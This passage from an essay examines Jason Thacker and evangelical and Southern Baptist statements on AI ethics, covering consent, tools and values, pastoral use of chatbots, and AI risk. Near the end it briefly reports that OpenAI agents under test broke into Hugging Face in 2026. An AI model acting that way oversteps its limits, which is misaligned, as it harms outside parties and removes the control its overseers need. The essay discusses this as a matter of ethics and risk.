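Swamidass objected to more than the rule on consent. He was glad to see religious leaders discussing AI, but he found the document "disappointing". He compared it with the Lausanne Covenant of 1974, an important evangelical declaration that 2,300 delegates from 150 countries adopted after an open drafting process. He wrote that most of the ERLC's signers were relatively conservative American Protestants, and he thought this explained why a document about AI affirmed just war and traditional marriage. He has a point about the word "Evangelical" in the title, since an evangelical pacifist could not sign Article 10 even if she agreed with Thacker about AI.

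Swamidass also complained that almost none of the signers were experts in AI. In an online discussion, *The "Evangelical" Statement on AI*, one participant counted 15 pastors, 29 people at universities, 18 leaders of Christian organizations and 7 people in media. Another saw nobody with a background in computer science apart from "one guy from Amazon", presumably Parker. The count is informal, but it supports Swamidass's complaint.

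Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, defended the signers in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). He argued that they needed little technical expertise because they were restating what Christians have always believed about people and machines. Swamidass had worried that the signers were forbidding self-driving cars from making life-and-death choices. Bartlett answered that the engineers remain responsible for those choices, even if they leave the details to a large amount of data.

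Bartlett is persuasive about the cars, and his defense works well for the articles on human nature. It is much weaker for Articles 4 to 11, where the signers set rules for medical data and weapons, because anyone who makes rules for a practice needs to know how it works. Bartlett also doesn't address the objection about consent.

Swamidass also objected to the line in Article 12 that "God alone has the power to create life", which he thought seemed to make artificial minds either impossible or immoral. He would have preferred a list of questions, such as how engineers would know if they had built a mind. In a follow-up, *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he quoted a fellow scientist, Jordan Mantha, who feared that Christians who respond before engaging with the science will miss the harder questions.

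The experts Christianity Today consulted were kinder, though the magazine had a stake in the statement because its editor in chief had signed it. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, praised "a pioneering move" and thought religious belief gave the signers a more systematic approach than Facebook or Google had shown, but he found them weaker on the practical problems of new technology. Parker, by contrast, liked the document for "staying in its lane" and not trying to be a technical paper, but found it "anemic" on how sin affects AI development and wanted a more positive vision of what AI could do for society. Michael Paulus of Seattle Pacific University wanted more theological and technological diversity but called it a constructive first step.

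Thacker told the magazine at the launch that Christians needed "a common starting point" for judging hard cases. This partly answers the critics, because a starting point doesn't have to cover research waivers, but it doesn't justify calling consent "requisite" if there are good exceptions.

### How Southern Baptists used it

Nathan Lents, a biologist who does not share the Southern Baptists' faith, supported Swamidass on The Human Evolution Blog (2019). He warned that a denomination's doctrinal claims about a young science tend to harden.

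The Southern Baptist Convention took up the subject four years later, in June 2023, when messengers in New Orleans adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which cites the 2019 Statement by name. According to Baptist Press (2023), Thacker was a consultant to the committee that presented the resolution and spoke at its press conference. Kristen Ferguson, the committee's vice chair, said the popularity of generative AI over the previous six months had persuaded members that it was time to address the subject. The messengers resolved that human dignity must be central to any regulation of AI, and called on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with the utmost care. They encouraged users to be honest and never to use AI to deceive people or take unjust advantage of them.

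The ERLC (2023) announced that the SBC was the first national denomination to pass a definitive statement on AI ethics, and that the resolution would be the cornerstone of its advocacy on the issue. Lents was partly right, because the resolution adopted the main beliefs of the 2019 Statement but left out its detailed rules. It has nothing on consent, weapons or sex robots, which were the parts of the Statement that most needed expert advice.

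At their state convention on 17–18 November 2026, Alabama Baptist messengers passed a resolution on AI without changing the proposed text, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). They warned against deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots. They also declared that human beings have a dignity and moral responsibility that "no machine can possess or confer", as quoted in Yaffee's *No machine bears the image of God* (2026). That declaration is very close to Articles 1 and 3, although Baptists who share Thacker's reading of Genesis could have arrived at it without him.

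The Alabama messengers' concern about speed is new. The 2019 signers wanted the church to act before AI changed their communities, but they didn't ask anyone to slow AI down. The Alabama messengers urged elected leaders and developers to be patient enough that development doesn't outpace people's ability to "understand, test, and govern these systems". They didn't specify what patience would require. It could mean anything from a few more weeks of testing to a legal moratorium.

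## Is AI only a tool, and should Christians fear it?

Thacker thinks AI is a tool, but one that changes whoever uses it, and that Christians have no reason to fear it. He worries less about dangerous machines than about what everyday use does to people. He was telling Christians to slow down with technology years before the Alabama messengers asked AI developers to be patient. Since 2019 he has explained much more fully how tools change people, while his response to fear of AI has hardly changed.

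### *The Age of AI*

Zondervan published *The Age of AI* on 3 March 2020 and a paperback edition on 19 November 2024. (Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher used the same main title for a different book in 2021.) Thacker wrote his book for ordinary Christians who wonder whether robots will take their jobs or what smartphones are doing to their children. It opens with a chapter on Genesis and technology, then covers the self, medicine, family, work, war, data and the future. Most chapters begin with a story, explain the technology and then turn to the Bible.

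In the opening chapter, *Foundation*, Thacker recalls his family asking their Google Home Mini, a speaker that answers questions, for animal sounds because his oldest son was learning them. When it couldn't find one, it said it couldn't help right now, "But I am always learning." The reply struck Thacker because only people used to be able to learn vast amounts of information. He introduces the speaker as an assistant that never takes a break and never complains about its job. By 2025, in *You Are Not a Machine*, he was warning against this sort of language and asking readers why they call Siri or Alexa "she". The earlier story illustrates this worry well, since a toddler who is learning animal sounds could easily believe that a speaker that talks about its own learning is learning the way he does.

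Reviewers liked the book's aims more than its detail. George P. Wood, in the magazine *Influence*, recommended it as a good starting place. John Dyer, a theologian and programmer, praised Thacker's attention to the less obvious effects of technology. In medicine, for example, AI can find problems in scans that experienced doctors missed, but computers also tend to reduce patients to data. Dyer thought it was hard to give specific guidance on so many subjects in a short book, and noted that Thacker often introduces an issue and then urges readers to "step in and embrace wisdom".

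Raymond Stewart, an independent scholar who reviewed the book in 2026, found it readable and admired its concern for human dignity, but he wanted more argument. Thacker asks what moral guidelines people should give medical AI but doesn't answer. He also supports developing AI weapons as a deterrent, because other countries will build them anyway. Stewart replies that nobody would accept this reasoning for biological weapons. This is a strong objection, and to meet it Thacker would have to explain how AI weapons differ from biological ones.

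The book is also dated. Thacker's usual examples of AI are Siri and Alexa. He expected sex robots, but by 2026 people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people. The paperback has the same 192 pages as the hardcover, so it was probably an unrevised reprint.

### From neutral uses to tools with values

A tool is morally neutral if it has no values of its own, so that only its use can be good or bad. In Article 2 of the 2019 Statement, the signers deny that "the use of AI is morally neutral". Someone who thinks tools are neutral could sign that, because they can still think it is good to build a house with a hammer and wrong to hit a neighbor with one.

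Thacker went further in his book the next year and denied that technology itself is neutral, though he wasn't very consistent. A little later he described how the printing press spread both Bibles and pornography, and called technology "amoral in that sense". He also wrote that a tool designed for evil isn't itself evil. He seems to mean that a tool can't sin but can still change people.

In his 2025 essay, Thacker borrowed a fuller account from the media theorist Neil Postman, who argued that every tool inclines its users to see the world in one way and to value some things over others. According to the old saying, everything looks like a nail to a person with a hammer, and Postman added that everything looks like data to a person with a computer. Thacker added that people with powerful AI will begin to see humanity itself as a machine.

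The SBC's 2023 resolution already described AI tools as "designed with distinct values and purposes in mind". Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) says that all tools "reflect and push the values of their creators" and of the wider culture, especially efficiency and convenience. This claim about the tools themselves is much stronger than Article 2.

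Christopher Jones, a historian at Union University, argues in Mere Orthodoxy's *American Evangelicals Long for the Embrace of the Machine God* that many evangelicals treat morality as a matter of individual choice and so assume that tools are neutral. His example is the sentence in Article 2 that describes using AI in line with God's will as obedience. Jones doesn't mention the denial in the same article, but it covers only the *use* of AI, so his reading is fairer than it first appears. However, his complaint that evangelicals give no deep thought to how tools shape people doesn't fit Thacker's work, which has addressed that subject since 2020.

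### Influence and responsibility

The Brentwood drafters hold that tools shape their users' values and that users are responsible before God for how they use those tools. It may seem unfair to blame people for habits a product encouraged.

A pastor with a second job has only Saturday night to write his sermon. A chatbot gives him a clean draft in seconds, which he edits and preaches. The next week he starts later because he knows how quickly he can get a draft. After a year he no longer reads the Bible passage closely, and he thinks of a sermon as a document to finish. The company designed the chatbot to be fast and easy, and he now wants his preaching to be fast and easy too. But he chose to use the software each week, just as a man whose friends urge him to drink still chooses to drive home.

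The two claims are therefore compatible, as long as the tool leaves its user a real choice. This is why Thacker does not fully agree with Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian who has influenced him a great deal. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, Ellul described a drive toward efficiency that was no longer under human control. He thought that little could stop it except a devastating nuclear war, an act of God or a sudden change of heart by everyone. In a 2023 interview, which Mere Fidelity's *Replay* podcast aired again in 2026, Thacker said that Ellul goes "a tad too far", because people still have some power to act and must answer for how they use it. But he also rejects the opposite view, *instrumentalism*, which holds that technology is merely a tool. In 2022 he told the Beatrice Institute that there was some truth in both positions.

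One of the podcast's hosts, Alastair Roberts, was not sure that people "use" the technologies around them. Nobody decided to adopt the car and then build a society around it, he said, but people now live in that society and can hardly opt out. His co-host Matthew Lee Anderson pointed out that some people did make decisions about this, as when President Eisenhower built freeways and Los Angeles chose cars over mass transit. If Anderson is right, people are still responsible for a car-dependent city, but the planners are more responsible than a commuter who has no other way to get to work. Likewise, people who develop AI should be more responsible for its effects than people who have little choice but to use it. The Brentwood drafters mention developers, but they wrote for ministers, and nearly all their guidance is about use.

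### The Brentwood Statement

Lifeway produced the statement alongside a 2026 Lifeway Research survey of U.S. Protestant pastors and churchgoers. Waggoner reports that 10% of the pastors used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it. Another 18% were waiting for better examples of how it could help them, 18% were deliberately avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it. Among churchgoers, 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not and 11% were unsure. Many pastors who are trying out AI therefore probably have churchgoers who are worried about it.

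On 10 April 2026 a group of pastors, professors and representatives of the SBC's entities met at Lifeway's headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to craft the statement. Lifeway released the text on 8 June, before the SBC's annual meeting. It has seven principles for ministers:

1. *Pursue wisdom.* Ask whether to use a tool, not only whether it is possible.
2. *Champion God-given dignity.* Keep the line between people and machines clear.
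3. *Promote truth and fidelity.* Teach people to tell truth from falsehood.
4. *Cultivate trust and integrity.* Be open about using AI, check what it produces and never plagiarize.
5. *Protect privacy.* Take great care before giving an AI system anyone's personal information.
6. *Represent and proclaim the kingdom of God.* Never present AI as a substitute for missionaries or evangelists.
7. *Model faithful leadership.* Neither embrace nor reject AI without thinking.

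The drafters repeatedly distinguish between helping a minister and replacing one. They allow AI in brainstorming, research, writing and editing, if ministers use it wisely, but they insist that it can't replace the work of studying, preparing and teaching. This distinction is hard to apply to preaching, because research and writing are a large part of studying and preparing.

The ERLC research team had offered a more practical rule in its 2025 guide for churches, that a pastor should study the passage himself before turning to AI. The team describes a pastor who preaches AI-drafted sermons after light editing, and rejects the practice. It argues that studying is one of the ways God changes the preacher, and that a congregation suffers when its pastor hasn't done it. The Brentwood drafters add that ministers should discuss their use of AI openly with other leaders and the congregation, and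 that a need for secrecy may be a warning sign. Openness wouldn't solve everything, because a congregation might happily accept AI sermons while its pastor learned nothing from them.

The Brentwood drafters are stricter about counseling. They say AI should "never replace counseling, personal discipleship, and mentoring", because it is impersonal however warm it sounds. The ERLC team considers a woman who faces a long wait for a counselor and has found a service that uses a therapy chatbot. The team strongly discourages her from using it, and wants her pastor and other church members to support her and find her further help. That is good advice if her church has suitable people, but otherwise she may have to choose between a chatbot and nothing, and the team doesn't discuss which would be better.

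### A teenager attached to a chatbot

In another of the ERLC team's cases, two parents come to their pastor about their teenage son. He has been withdrawing from people and talking to a chatbot because he is lonely. They think he is becoming emotionally attached to it, and they have found conversations about sexuality and self-harm in his chat history.

The chatbot is the guide's clearest example of a tool that isn't neutral. The team is disturbed that companies design AI to imitate human contact. A chatbot is available at any hour and never needs the boy's help or patience. The team admits that such "relationships" are easier than human ones, as many young people find. If the boy gets used to company that requires nothing of him, he may find other teenagers harder to put up with and go back to the chatbot. The team therefore doubts that more technology will cure his loneliness.

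It advises the parents to talk with him honestly, share access to his devices, use parental controls fully and get professional help if needed. A ban may sometimes be necessary but won't be enough, because he also needs people who will keep spending time with him. The team asks churches to invest in youth ministries and to discuss sexuality, purpose and other questions that teenagers now take to chatbots.

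Most of this is sensible, but the team lists professional help last among its immediate steps. When a child has been discussing self-harm, his parents should get that help at once rather than wait to see how the family conversations go. Stewart mentions lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in users' suicides, including that of a 16-year-old.

The claim that users are responsible is also weaker in this case. A lonely boy has much less control over his habits than a pastor with a deadline, so more of the responsibility belongs to his parents and the company that designed the chatbot. The ERLC team says that technologists and policymakers "must wake up" to the effects of these products, but it doesn't specify what either group should change.

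### General AI and transhumanism

The signers of the 2019 Statement expect AI to outdo people at many things, but in Article 12 they say they do not fear the future, because God knows everything and nothing people create can thwart his plan. The Brentwood drafters likewise write that God controls the development of AI and that nothing people make will surprise him. Thacker agrees, saying in the Salvation Army's *Following Jesus in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that none of this "catches the Lord off guard".

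Since at least the 2023 interview, Thacker has doubted that machines will ever match the full breadth of human intelligence. He said then that his children, aged six and four, already had a general intelligence that he thought machines would never reach. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI. Thacker said in WORLD's *The ethics of generative AI* (2023) that he was glad the letter raised concern, but that "six months isn't going to change that much". He spent most of his answer on fake news. In the 2025 interview he compared the idea of robots waking up and taking over to the plot of a Hollywood thriller.

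But Thacker could be right that no machine will ever have an inner life and still be wrong to treat a loss of control as fiction. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't have to be conscious to do it. Roberts made a similar point in 2023 when he said that a machine can take someone's job even if it isn't intelligent.

Thacker ends *The Age of AI* by arguing that the greatest danger is people using AI to dishonor God and one another, not an AI that takes over the world. Stewart thinks events have proved Thacker right, and the sexual images made with Grok fit this claim. The Hugging Face break-in fits less well, because OpenAI was testing its agents, not using them to attack anyone. Thacker's teaching on the Fall can explain the break-in better than his conclusion, since he expects even well-meant work to have unintended consequences.

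Thacker takes transhumanism more seriously. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Thacker objects that people are not just "bodies that should be upgraded at will". He also finds it paradoxical that people treat one another as simple machines while trusting machines to solve their problems, a point Wood highlights in his review. In a 2026 interview, Reformed Forum's *Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, Thacker discussed transhumanism as an attempt at self-salvation, in which people look to technology for the life beyond death that Christians expect from Christ. He rejected both utopian promises and dystopian fear.

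### How much risk to accept

Some Baptists start instead with the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, Monte (2026) asks readers of Baptist News Global to think carefully about why Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, resigned. She also cites a researcher at one of those companies who estimates a more than 1 in 10 chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade.

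Trust in God's rule can't show that this estimate is too high. Christians believe that God ruled history even while the Black Death killed tens of millions of people. A disaster could kill a great many people without defeating God's plan, even if Article 12 implies that AI will never wipe out humanity because that plan includes people. Trust in God's rule also doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept a risk of 1 in 10, or 1 in 10,000, for the sake of better medicine.

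Roberts asked Thacker who has the right to impose such risks on a whole population, and who should answer for the damage. Thacker called it a huge question and said he had no formula. He repeated two questions from the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff, about who decides and who decides who decides. He wanted government, industry and individuals all to act, but expected change to start with individuals, which is an odd place to start when one company can impose the risk on everybody.

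The best reply on his behalf is that trusting God calls for stewardship, not passivity. In his article for Radical, Thacker writes that God has equipped Christians to "move forward", and a steward must answer for the care he takes. Under Deuteronomy 22:8, for example, anyone who builds a house must put a parapet around the roof or bear the guilt if somebody falls off. An Israelite who trusted God still had to build the parapet. But stewardship doesn't specify how safe an AI system must be before a company may release it, just as the verse doesn't specify how high the parapet should be.

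Being unafraid might even make people more careful, because those who aren't panicking about a rival may find it easier to stop and run another test. Companies and governments often justify moving fast by saying that someone else will build the technology if they don't. Thacker accepted that argument for AI weapons in 2020, but by 2023 he sounded much less comfortable with it and called the problem daunting.

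Thacker's rejection of transhumanism offers more guidance on risk than his trust in God's rule does, although he doesn't present it that way. People who hope that AI will abolish death have a reason to take large risks. Thacker believes that only Christ can defeat death, so for him AI can offer at most better medicine, easier work and other ordinary benefits. He should therefore accept much less danger to get them.
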